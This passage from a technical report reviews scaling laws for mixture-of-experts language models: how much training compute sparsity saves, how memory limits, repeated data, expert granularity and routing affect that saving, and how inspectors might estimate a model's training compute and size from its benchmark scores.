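The joint law from Ludziejewski and colleagues shows how both findings can be right. In its parameter term, extra experts lower the loss up to about 13 billion active parameters and raise it slightly beyond that. In its data term, they lower the loss from about 2 billion tokens upwards. If every model trains on 100 billion tokens, a model with 32 experts has a lower loss than a dense model by 0.13 at 1 billion active parameters, 0.09 at 10 billion and 0.07 at 100 billion. With a fixed amount of training text, the benefit therefore shrinks as models grow. Leverage increases slowly if the text grows along with the model, as it does when developers use their compute well.

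How it behaves beyond the experiments depends on whether sparsity changes the constants in the scaling law or the exponents. Suppose that loss, measured above some minimum that no model can beat, follows A_d / C^p for dense models and A_s / C^q for sparse ones. Setting the two equal gives

leverage = (A_d / A_s)^(1/p) × C_sparse^(q/p − 1)

If sparsity changes only the constant, then p equals q, the last factor is 1, and leverage is the same at every scale. An inspector could then measure it on small models and apply it to large ones. If the exponents differ, leverage changes with scale. A sparse exponent one tenth larger than the dense one raises leverage by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute. Tian and colleagues found this rate of growth at an activation ratio of 3.1%. For 32 experts, the law from Ludziejewski and colleagues implies growth of about 9% per tenfold increase.

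There is also a theoretical argument that sparsity changes only the constants. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives an upper limit on a sparse model's error from three parts. The first reflects how closely a network with a given number of active parameters can approximate the right answer. The second comes from the finite number of training examples, and the third from the many ways the router could assign tokens to experts. The first two have the same exponents as in a dense model with that many active parameters, and the third grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. But this limit is a worst-case guarantee, which Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents as a conservative baseline that trained models may well beat, so it doesn't rule out the growth that the experiments show.

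The fitted laws agree fairly well near the scale of the experiments but diverge beyond it. The table gives the leverage each law implies at 10^21 FLOP and at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figures for Tian and colleagues are calculated with the best granularity and with the budget entered directly into their formula. For the other two laws, the budget is that of the dense run.

| Fitted law | 1 in 8, at 10^21 | 1 in 32, at 10^21 | 1 in 8, at 10^25 | 1 in 32, at 10^25 |
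|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 14 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 3.5 | 6.6 | 22 | 77 |

A leverage of 77 is hard to believe. It arises because the sparsity term in the law from Abnar and colleagues remains even when a model has unlimited parameters and text. Under this law, the lowest loss a dense model could reach is 1.40, while a model with one in 32 experts active could reach 1.20. As the sparse model's loss approaches 1.40, a dense model needs more and more compute to match it, and beyond that point no amount is enough. Ludziejewski and colleagues instead assumed that all designs share the same minimum loss. The choice between these assumptions makes little difference at 10^21 FLOP.

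Sarkar and colleagues fitted an extended version of the same formula to their own runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Like Abnar and colleagues, they found that sparser models reached a lower loss at every budget. But their exponent for the sparsity term has the opposite sign, so in their fit sparsity raises the minimum loss, from about 0.50 in a dense model to 0.58 in one with 95% of its parameters inactive. (Losses from different studies aren't comparable, because the text differs.) With experts a quarter of the usual width, their coefficients imply that going from 50% inactive parameters to 95% cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4.0 at 10^21 FLOP, but only by 2.1 at 10^25. They warn that their data don't determine this exponent by itself. The two teams used nearly the same equation and their observations agree, but their fits give opposite predictions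 for frontier models.

These studies used far less compute than frontier training runs. The biggest budget Abnar and colleagues used was 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold and about 1/3,300 of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Ling-mini-beta, which had a leverage of 7, used about 1/650 of V3's compute. At V3's compute, its leverage would be about 9 with the growth implied by Ludziejewski and colleagues, about 14 with that implied by Tian and colleagues, and below 7 with a decline like the one implied by Sarkar and colleagues. These extrapolations are untested, because none of the studies trained a dense model at that scale. The saving is unlikely to have disappeared, though, since all the studies that let the amount of text grow with compute found that sparse models outperformed dense ones throughout the range they tested.

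### The saving costs memory

None of these comparisons limits the sparse model's total parameters. Ling-mini-beta has almost three times as many parameters as the dense model it matches. Sparsity saves less training compute when the model has to fit into a fixed amount of memory.

In *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared sparse and dense models with equal total parameters and training compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, sparse models did best with about 20% of their parameters active. With 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP, the best sparse model beat the dense one by 0.0064 bits per character, a measure similar to loss, but was 0.0049 worse than a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two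 dense models suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the sparse one.

Abnar and colleagues also found that, for models of a fixed total size, the best degree of sparsity rises with model size and falls as the compute budget grows. A summary list in their paper mistakenly reverses the second trend. Li and colleagues dispute that the best sparsity depends on size and suspect that Abnar and colleagues undertrained their models. Li and colleagues describe those models as trained with 10^20 FLOP, but the budgets went up to 10^21 FLOP.

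Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated how memory limits affect the best number of experts. If the finished model must fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the best choice under their scaling law is at least 32 experts for a training budget of 10^21 FLOP, 16 for 10^22, 8 for 10^23 and a dense model for 10^24. With eight such chips, it is still 16 experts at 10^24. Developers who train a small model for a very long time so that it runs cheaply on one chip may therefore have good reason to make it dense or only mildly sparse. Developers of the largest models can spread them over many chips and have more to gain from sparsity.

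### More tokens for each active parameter

A sparse model also needs more training text than a dense model with the same compute budget. Under the joint law, the optimal dense model for 10^22 FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens, while the optimal model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 137 billion tokens. That is about 5 tokens per active parameter for the dense model and 11 for the sparse one. At 10^20 FLOP the ratios are 6 and 37. The fits by Tian and colleagues also give the sparse model more text and fewer operations per token, but in those fits the difference between sparse and dense models widens with compute, whereas under the joint law it narrows.

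To match the loss of the dense model with 18.8 billion parameters, a model with 32 experts needs 5.7 billion active parameters and 88 billion tokens, which is about as much text as the dense model needs. In the table based on Abnar and colleagues, the sparse models need somewhat less text than the dense one. Under the joint law, sparse models need more text in smaller runs, with 17 billion tokens compared with 10 billion for a dense run of 10^20 FLOP. Near the top of the tested range, sparsity therefore saves compute mainly by reducing the compute per token, and it saves little or no text.

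Large models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter. The dense Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, estimated from its compute, or only 39 per parameter. A developer who wants to use V3's leverage to train a better model, rather than to save compute, needs more text than a dense run with the same compute would use. Once new text runs out, developers usually train on the same text several times.

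### Repeated text

Repeating training data hurts sparse models more than dense ones. In a September 2026 study, Jha and colleagues trained both kinds with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. They kept the total number of tokens fixed at about 20 per active parameter and reduced the amount of different text, so the models repeated it more often. Dense models could make about 8 passes over the text before their loss on new text rose much, while sparse models with the same active parameters began to get worse at 4. The sparse models still had lower loss than the dense models up to 16 passes, but had higher loss at 32. Both kinds had used the same compute, so the leverage at 32 passes was below 1.

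The damage from repetition depends on total parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it hurt sparse models with 80 million active parameters and between 158 and 244 million in total. Jha and colleagues suggest that routing contributes. The router settles early in training and then sends most tokens to the same experts every time, so each expert trains repeatedly on its own small share of the text and starts to memorise it.

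They could prevent much of this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. With strong dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes over the data. But strong dropout made models worse when there was little repetition, and no method they tried fully made up for the missing text.

Li and colleagues had reported more favorable results in 2025. Their sparse models lost only a little from passing over the same text up to about 8 times, and two passes often gave better results than the same number of new tokens. Two differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. The best models of Li and colleagues had a fifth of their parameters active, which makes them less sparse than most of those that Jha and colleagues trained, and they never reached the 16 to 32 passes at which the advantage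 reversed. Repetition did lower their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four choices per question. After further training on example answers, their best 7-billion-parameter design scored 32.9% when all its pretraining text was new and 24.6%, no better than guessing, when the text was repeated.

Developers rarely repeat all their training data equally often. They may train on a small collection such as an encyclopaedia many times and on general web text just once. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated computer code with new web text, the loss on code rose as before, but the loss on web text rose only if code made up at least half the mixture. A sparse model trained this way could keep most of its leverage on general text but lose it in subjects where text is scarce.

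## How the number of experts, their size and the routing change the saving

Two sparse models with the same active and total parameters can still differ in the number and width of their experts and in how the router distributes tokens among them. An investigator inferring compute from performance needs to know which of these details change the efficiency leverage enough to affect the estimate. The activation ratio has the largest measured effect, followed by granularity. Most other features that researchers have varied change the compute needed for a given performance by about a tenth or less. The exceptions are routers that pick a single expert per token or use the experts very unevenly.

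### Three designs at one budget

With its fitted coefficients, the leverage formula from Tian and colleagues reads

leverage = Â^x

x = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

Â = A + 0.0163

A is the activation ratio and C is the compute budget in FLOP. G is twice the hidden width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token) divided by the width of one expert. This is half the granularity defined earlier, which compares the expert with an ordinary feed-forward network four times the hidden width. The original formula also caps Â, but the fitted cap is too high to have any effect.

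The paper doesn't give the bases of its logarithms, but using base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduces its prediction of a leverage above 7 at 10^22 FLOP. These bases also put the best G at about 11, within the range of 8 to 12 that the experiments support. The paper describes the coefficient of log C as positive, but the fitted value is negative, as it must be for leverage to grow with compute.

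For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, with one expert in eight active and G = 2, the first two terms of x give 1.23 − 1.674 = −0.444. The granularity terms add −0.100, so x is −0.544. Â is 0.125 + 0.0163 = 0.1413, and 0.1413 to the power −0.544 is 2.9. The next two designs each change one feature.

| Experts active | G | Granularity | x | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2 | 4 | −0.54 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 32 | 2 | 4 | −0.54 | 5.3 |
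| 1 in 32 | 12 | 24 | −0.65 | 7.2 |

Quadrupling the number of experts multiplies the leverage by 1.8. Splitting each expert into six smaller ones and activating six times as many multiplies it by a further 1.4.

Tian and colleagues assumed in their formula that the features act mostly independently, because they lacked the resources to test them in combination. They name this assumption as a main limitation of their work.

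### The activation ratio

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) supports the first step in the table with a much larger grid of over 2,000 small models, with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. The researchers varied the number of experts and their width separately. For a given amount of arithmetic per token, adding idle experts kept improving the models, even when the experts together held 128 times as many parameters as one token used. Splitting an ordinary feed-forward network into two, four or eight smaller ones, all active, made the models worse, so the benefit comes from the extra parameters and not from the splitting.

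The exception was at 10 and 20 million active parameters, where every sparse model did worse than the dense one until the researchers gave the models 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively. Leverage can therefore be below 1 in very small runs, though these are far too small to interest a regulator.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, September 2025) seems to disagree. It reports 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent and concludes that models can be too sparse. Its law predicts loss from five factors: total parameters N, active parameters Nₐ, training tokens D, the number of active experts K, and the fraction s of those experts that are shared.

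L = g × (1/N^α + k/Nₐ^α + h · Nₐ/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Nₐ^α + ε

g = 0.158 K + 7.24/K + 5.14 s² − 3.24 s

The other constants are α = 0.238, β = 0.469, a = 38.1, b = 27,129, c = 31.1, h = 0.045, k = 0.0013 and ε = 1.82.

More active parameters lower the term c/Nₐ^α but raise the term h · Nₐ/N, so each total size has a best number of active parameters. Under this law, the best number is 40% of the total for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V3. Loss rises beyond that point because the total was kept constant in the experiments by using fewer experts as each one got wider. In one series with 2.4 billion total parameters, the experts grew from 112 to 1,344 units wide while their number fell from 260 to 18, which left the router very few combinations to choose from.

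These optima come from comparing models with the same total parameters and the same training text, so they do not measure leverage. At the theoretical optimum, DeepSeek-V3 would have had 148 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and its training would have taken four times the compute. Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical. When they stopped adding active parameters at the point where activating another 1% of the total lowered loss by less than 0.005, the best active share fell to between 5% and 9%.

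With the active parameters held constant, every term that contains N shrinks as the developer adds experts, so the law also implies that sparser is better. At 10^22 FLOP, with the budget split optimally between parameters and text, it implies that lowering the active share of parameters from 12.5% to 5% cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a similar factor, 1.5, for the same change in the activation ratio. The teams therefore appear to disagree about extreme sparsity because they held different quantities constant.

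### Granularity and the number of active experts

The studies also use different units to describe the same layer. The table below describes the 64-expert version of the example layer from the first section (hidden width 1,000, ordinary network 4,000, experts 2,000, two chosen) in these units.

| Study | Measure of sparsity | Value | Measure of expert size | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Share of experts idle | 96.9% | None | – |
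| Tian and colleagues | Active experts / all experts | 3.1% | 2 × hidden width / expert width | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Active parameters / total parameters | 4.6% | Number of active experts | 2 |
| Li, Rothermel and colleagues | All expert parameters / active ones | 32 | Expert width / ordinary width | 1/2 |

The recommendations are closer than they look when all are expressed as granularity. Tian and colleagues advise a G of 8 to 12, which is a granularity of 16 to 24. Zhao and colleagues find that loss is lowest with about seven active experts, because 0.158 K + 7.24/K has its minimum at K = 6.8. Their main designs have five active experts, each about 0.7 times the hidden width. Dividing the same total width among seven makes each about half the hidden width, which is a granularity of about 8. Li, Rothermel and colleagues recommend experts a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward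 network, which is a granularity of 4.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues think their disagreement with Tian's team probably arises because that team tied expert width to the number of experts. This explanation seems too weak, because anyone who compares designs with equal total parameters has to trade width against number. Li, Rothermel and colleagues do so themselves when they look for the best width.

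The size of the models is a more likely cause. In the grid by Li, Rothermel and colleagues, the best granularity was 2 to 4 with 50 million active parameters, 4 to 8 with 110 million, and 8 or more with 300 million. Larger models therefore seem to benefit from finer experts, and the two teams covered different parts of that trend. The largest runs by Li, Rothermel and colleagues used about 10^19 FLOP, while those by Tian and colleagues used up to 6 × 10^20. Tuning may also contribute. Li, Rothermel and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, although they found that the best rate varied with both active and total parameters. Tian and colleagues adjusted theirs to each compute budget.

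Krajewski and colleagues reported that finer experts always lower the loss. Tian and colleagues later found that the loss falls and then rises as experts get finer. They attribute the difference mainly to their use of finer experts and to their tuning.

The disagreement over granularity makes little difference to compute. With one expert in 32 active at 10^22 FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a leverage of 5.3 at a granularity of 4, 6.4 at 8, 7.1 at 16 and 7.2 at 24. Moving from the granularity Zhao and colleagues favour to the one Tian and colleagues favour raises leverage by 12%.

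The law from Zhao and colleagues also gives an estimate of how much extra compute the opposite change would require. At 10^22 FLOP, with one twentieth of the parameters active, a difference of 0.01 in loss is equivalent to nearly a fifth of the compute. This is an extrapolation, because such a model would have about 127 billion total parameters and the largest in the study had 9 billion. The best designs in the granularity experiments by Tian and colleagues had 12 to 18 active experts, counting shared ones. The law from Zhao and colleagues predicts that a model with that many would need between 3% and 9% more compute than one with seven for the same loss.

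Models with very few active experts need more compute. The same law implies that a model with two active experts needs about 15% more compute than one with seven, and a model with one needs about 50% more. The 50% figure is the least certain, because Zhao and colleagues ran their single-expert models only at small sizes and left them out of the fit. Still, Li, Rothermel and colleagues also found that models with one active expert fell below the trend for the rest. They suggest that the router learns poorly when each token corrects the score of only one expert, since it can't learn how experts compare. This may partly explain why the joint law from Ludziejewski and colleagues, who sent each token to a single expert, gives only about half the leverage found in other studies.

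The experts in a layer usually have the same width, but they don't have to. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tried layers with two sizes of expert. The results fell between those of the two matching layers with equal-sized experts, so mixing sizes brought no gain. Mixing sizes also makes active parameters harder to count, because two tokens may use experts of different sizes.

### Shared experts

Shared experts are meant to learn common patterns so that the other experts don't each have to. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. Tian and colleagues found that loss was lowest when a small part of the active experts was shared, and recommend one shared expert for large runs. Zhao and colleagues call shared experts essential, and put the best proportion at 31% of the active experts. But Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that adding a shared expert left their models no better or slightly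 worse in every design they tried.

The models differed in size here too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, noise could hide the effect in small models trained on little text, and the pattern became clearer as models grew. Li, Rothermel and colleagues mostly used smaller models. Their shared expert also took up between an eighth and a half of the active expert width, and the top of that range is more than either of the other teams recommends.

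Whoever is right about shared experts, the difference in compute is small. Under the law from Zhao and colleagues, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and no shared expert has a loss only 0.0023 higher than one with the best share, which corresponds to about 4% of the compute. At the scale of DeepSeek-V3, the loss difference is slightly smaller, at 0.002, but corresponds to around a tenth of the compute. The loss curve flattens as compute grows, so a larger model needs a larger percentage increase in compute to close the same gap.

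Shared experts can cause a bigger error through the activation ratio. Tian and colleagues define the ratio to include them, but they give a ratio of 3.1% for a layer with 2 of 64 ordinary experts active plus one shared expert, which leaves the shared one out. Including it gives 3 out of 65, or 4.6%. At 10^22 FLOP and G = 2, the formula then returns a leverage of 4.5 instead of 5.3. Anyone using the formula should leave shared experts out of the ratio, as Tian and colleagues did in the experiments behind it, but still count them as active parameters.

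### Attention, experts and dense layers

Developers also decide how to divide each token's arithmetic between attention and the experts. Tian and colleagues found that models did best with 30–40% of the arithmetic in attention, though any share from 20% to 50% gave nearly the same loss.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that the best division changes with scale. They fitted the best ratio of expert to attention operations as

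R = 6.7 × 10^−5 × q^−1.23 × C^(0.24 q^0.21)

where q is the share of experts active. They describe C sometimes as compute per token and sometimes as total training compute, but only the second gives sensible values. With 3% of experts active, attention should then take 50% of the arithmetic at 10^20 FLOP, 37% at 10^22 and 21% at 10^25. The trend is strong, but all three values lie within the range that Tian and colleagues found to be flat. The agreement isn't fully independent, since Tian is a co-author of both papers.

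Li, Jiang and colleagues also give a formula for the loss, which could show how much a poor division raises it. But the formula's terms are all positive and its printed constant is 13.7, so it always predicts a loss above 13.7. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. At least one printed value must be wrong, so the formula can't be used to convert loss into compute.

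*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the division in another way, using more than 670 sparse models trained with up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The models' loss barely changed as long as total parameters were between 18 and 25 times the active ones. Every model had 288 experts, of which each token used eight, plus one shared expert. Wan and colleagues varied the ratio of total to active parameters by moving arithmetic between the experts and the rest of the model. At a ratio of 18, the experts hold 55% of the active parameters, and at 25 they hold 77%. The result therefore shows how freely developers can divide the arithmetic at one fixed activation ratio, not which degree of sparsity is best.

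Wan and colleagues also varied the hidden width while keeping active parameters, total parameters and compute the same. The range of widths within 0.1% of the lowest loss grew with the compute budget. At their largest budget, 0.1% of the loss is worth 2–3% of the compute, according to the curve from Zhao and colleagues. Small models are more sensitive to their shape, so badly chosen shapes could distort the small experiments researchers use to derive leverage.

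Many sparse models have ordinary feed-forward networks in their first few layers. Tian and colleagues replaced the experts in the first one, two or three of 60 layers with dense networks that needed the same amount of arithmetic. Leverage relative to the fully sparse model stayed close to 1. The best number of dense layers rose from none at 10^18 FLOP to two or three at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but the gain was negligible. Dense layers do lower the total parameter count, and they avoid the uneven routing that tends to occur early in the network.

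### Routing and load balancing

Nearly all these experiments use top-k routing, the method described in the first section. Without correction, it tends to fail because experts that receive more tokens early in training learn faster. The router then sends them even more tokens, and the other experts hardly learn.

Developers usually counter this with a balancing loss, an extra penalty that training reduces along with the prediction error:

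balancing loss = n × Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, summed over the n experts

Here fᵢ is the fraction of assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With 16 experts and even routing, both are 1/16 for every expert and the sum is 1. If one expert gets half of the assignments and half of the probability, and the others share the rest equally, the sum is 4.3. Developers multiply the penalty by a small weight, often 0.01, because a strong penalty would push tokens towards unsuitable experts just to even out the load.

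DeepSeek adds a second method, which adjusts each expert's score up or down when the router picks the top k. After every training step, the software raises the adjustment for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many.

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it. If 16 experts each take 125 tokens from a batch of 1,000, the load is perfectly even and a token gets two experts on average. The total number of operations is fixed in advance, so the usual count works with k = 2. But some tokens may get five experts and others none. The choice for an early token also depends on later tokens, which a language model shouldn't use when predicting. Li, Rothermel and colleagues give these reasons for using top-k routing in their main experiments, so their results don't show how much compute expert choice would save.

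Poor balance makes a model less sparse than it looks. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each token to two, but only 16 of the experts ever receive tokens. The other 48 still count towards total parameters but have learned almost nothing. The layer behaves as if one expert in eight were active instead of one in 32. The formula from Tian and colleagues then gives a leverage of 2.9 at 10^22 FLOP instead of 5.3. An investigator who relied on the stated number of experts would expect almost twice the true saving.

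Trained models are usually far from that extreme. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) trained models with about 1 billion total parameters, in which the router picks 2 of 27 experts. With the standard router and a balancing weight of 0.01, the experts' loads typically differed from the average by about a third. By a common measure of evenness (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares), this is like spreading the tokens equally over 24 of the 27 experts.

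Once some balancing is in place, the exact method seems to matter little. Li, Rothermel and colleagues varied the balancing loss's weight between 0.0001 and 0.01, with and without DeepSeek's adjustment, and no setting was clearly best with up to 128 experts. With more experts, DeepSeek's adjustment made results worse, probably because its fixed step of 0.001 was too coarse. When Tian and colleagues cut the balancing loss to a tenth of its usual weight, their models got worse and the best granularity fell from about 24 to between 12 and 16, because a poorly balanced router can't make good use of many small experts.

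Software that processes every token, instead of dropping those that exceed an expert's capacity, gave a small but consistent improvement in the grid from Li, Rothermel and colleagues. The advantage disappeared in their models with the most experts.

Brogueira and colleagues also tested replacing softmax, which the router uses to turn scores into weights, with each of three functions that can give a chosen expert a weight of exactly zero. All three made the loss slightly worse, by 0.008 to 0.012 in the larger models. At their budget of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, that is equivalent to losing very roughly 5–8% of the compute. With one of the functions, 21% of tokens ended up with a single expert, so the average was 1.79 experts per token instead of the nominal two. If the software skips experts with zero weight, the operation count should use the lower figure.

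The same study suggests that developers can't easily change the number of active experts after training. When Brogueira and colleagues ran their softmax model with eight experts per token instead of the two used in training, its loss rose by 0.58. With sparsemax, one of the alternative functions, the loss rose by only 0.02.

### What to include in an estimate

Any compute estimate should account for the activation ratio, because changing it from one in eight to one in 32 nearly doubles the leverage. It should also account for granularity, but a rough value is enough. In the example above, if an investigator knows only that granularity is between 8 and 32, assuming a leverage of 6.8 gives an error of at most about 6%.

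The effects of shared experts, the division between attention and experts, dense early layers and the choice of router function can be included in the margin of error. Even if they all pointed in the same direction, the measured ones would add up to about 15% of the compute at the budgets considered here, half the 30% error the European Commission allows in a provider's own figure. If the differences in loss stayed the same at 10^25 FLOP, the flatter loss curve would roughly triple that percentage. It would still be small next to the disagreement between the fitted laws over leverage, which ranges from 4 to 77 at that scale with one expert in 32 active.

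This margin doesn't cover a router that picks only one expert per token or leaves many experts almost unused. Neither problem shows in the parameter counts, so an inspector with access to the developer's records should check how many experts each token used and how many tokens each expert received during training.

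## Which abilities follow total parameters and which follow active ones

The savings described so far hold at equal pretraining loss, but an outsider usually sees only benchmark scores. Inferring loss from scores assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on tests, which is only partly true when comparing sparse and dense models. Sparse models tend to be better at recalling facts than at multi-step tasks, so the compute an outsider infers depends on the choice of tests.

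### Why sparsity helps memory more

A model has to store any fact it can't work out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. With about 500 plausible years, the answer takes about 9 bits. Earlier research that Li cites puts a language model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one such date takes up a few parameters. Those parameters can sit in an expert that is idle most of the time, as long as the router sends the right questions to it.

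Multi-step reasoning depends more on active parameters, because each step needs the result of the one before. An expert that isn't active for a token contributes nothing to processing it, however much that expert has learned.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, turned both halves of this argument into proofs about transformers with a single layer, in which the router picks one expert. For memory, they asked how many parameters a model needs to learn n random inputs, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label. There are 2^n ways to assign the labels. A model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions, so W must be at least n / c. A dense model uses all of those parameters on every input. In a sparse model, the router can divide the inputs among K experts, so that each learns only n / K of them. If each input is a list of m numbers,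 the router itself needs K × m parameters, and the active parameters come to about

n / K + K × m

which is smallest when K = √(n / m). For a million inputs of 100 numbers each, the best K is 100. The sparse model then uses about 20,000 parameters per input, while the dense model needs around a million (ignoring constants and logarithms).

The reasoning task was to decide whether a two-step path connects a start point to a destination in a network of points joined by lines. The lines at the start and the lines at the destination appear in different parts of the input, so attention has to combine them into one list of numbers before any expert processes them. If the layer is too narrow, some of the information is lost at this stage, and no expert can recover it. The required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points, regardless of the number of experts. A dense layer 1,000 numbers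 wide can handle 1,000 points. A sparse layer with the same total parameters and 400 experts would be only 50 wide, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of experts.

The proof doesn't apply directly to large models, which have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps before answering. It also assumes limited width, but a sparse model can be as wide as its designer likes.

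Jelassi and colleagues then tested the argument on small models. In one task, the models memorised phone books of 100,000 to 3 million invented entries. The size of the largest book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameters, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in new networks of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy followed active parameters more closely.

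Models trained on 63 billion tokens of general or mathematical text showed a similar pattern. Sparse models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on tests of world knowledge such as TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but did worse than them on commonsense and maths tests. The larger sparse models also showed a bigger drop in accuracy than dense ones from maths problems in the training text to new problems, which suggests that they had memorised more of the answers.

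### Test scores at equal loss

Comparing a dense model with a sparse model that has the same total parameters favours the dense one, because it does more arithmetic per token. Someone inferring training compute from capability needs to know how the two models' abilities differ at equal loss.

Abnar and colleagues made this comparison with the models behind their scaling law, giving each model a few solved examples before every test. At equal loss, sparse and dense models made about the same number of errors on tests of language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge. Sparser models did somewhat worse at reading comprehension, which involves answering questions about a passage. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token when answering. The world-knowledge tests were TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and ARC, which consists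 of school science questions. Neither requires many rare facts, so these results are weak evidence about the kind of recall in the phone-book task.

If too little computation is the problem, letting the model write a longer answer might help. Abnar and colleagues tried this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. They tested existing Qwen1.5 models, several dense ones with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one sparse one, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. They varied answer length by having another model rewrite the ten solved examples in the prompt at lengths from about 5 to 100 words. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length, from 20% to 70% for the largest dense model but only from 1% to 5% for the smallest. The sparse model gained more per extra word than the trend among dense models would predict for its number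 of active parameters.

This result is weak evidence that longer answers make up for sparsity, because it comes from only one sparse model, which was not matched with a dense model of equal loss. Larger dense models also gained more from longer answers than smaller ones did. A sparse model is usually stronger than a dense one with the same active parameters, so it could gain more for that reason alone.

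Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning more systematically in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which each token used between 2 and 16. Each model was trained on 125 billion tokens, and about a quarter of the text was mathematical. As they added experts, training loss kept falling and TriviaQA scores kept improving, but GSM8K scores improved at first and then got worse. At equal loss, models with more active parameters did better at maths. Models trained mainly on code behaved in much the same way on programming tests.

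The number of training tokens per total parameter explains part of this. Maths scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. If more experts are added beyond that point, each one is trained on too little text to learn how to solve the problems, although the extra parameters still help with facts. More text should therefore allow more sparsity, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, close to their optimum, but their experiments are too small to show whether that optimum holds for a model of its size.

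| At equal loss, compared with dense or denser models | Factual knowledge | Language and commonsense | Reasoning or reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Sparse better | About equal | Maths about equal |
| Abnar and colleagues | About equal | About equal | Reading worse |
| Nakamura and colleagues | About equal | About equal | Maths worse |

In each row, sparse models do better on at least one kind of test than on another, and they never do relatively better on reasoning. But the studies differ on which ability the loss predicts. Jelassi and colleagues included their benchmarks' training questions in the pretraining text, which may have favoured models that memorise well. They also trained the models for the maths comparison mostly on mathematical text, so models with equal loss were already close to equally good at maths.

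An inspector who infers a sparse model's loss from its test scores, using dense models as the baseline, may underestimate the loss if most of the tests are on rare facts and overestimate it if most are on maths. A balanced set of tests reduces this error, but the studies are too inconsistent to give a correction factor.

### Whether reasoning training closes the gap

Developers now train most leading models to reason after pretraining, which could in principle remove the difference. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. They also had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised GSM8K scores for all the models, but those with too many experts still did worse than those with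 fewer.

This test was small, because the models practised only on GSM8K's training problems, while a frontier model's reasoning training covers far more subjects and uses far more compute. DeepSeek-R1, a sparse model, reasons well after such training. But to learn whether the training narrowed the gap, researchers would have to give the same training to a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

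### Estimating size from rare facts

If recall follows total parameters, a test of obscure facts should reveal roughly how large a closed model is. Li wrote 1,400 questions for such a test, some with the help of a language model and others from databases of facts and researchers. They range from the capital of Norway to the country where a mountain called Tadekho Hill is located. Li sorted them into seven levels of difficulty by which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven levels.

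To calibrate the test, Li used 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

N is the total number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, so a five-point error changes the estimated size by a factor of two. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Estimates from a model's speed and price are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

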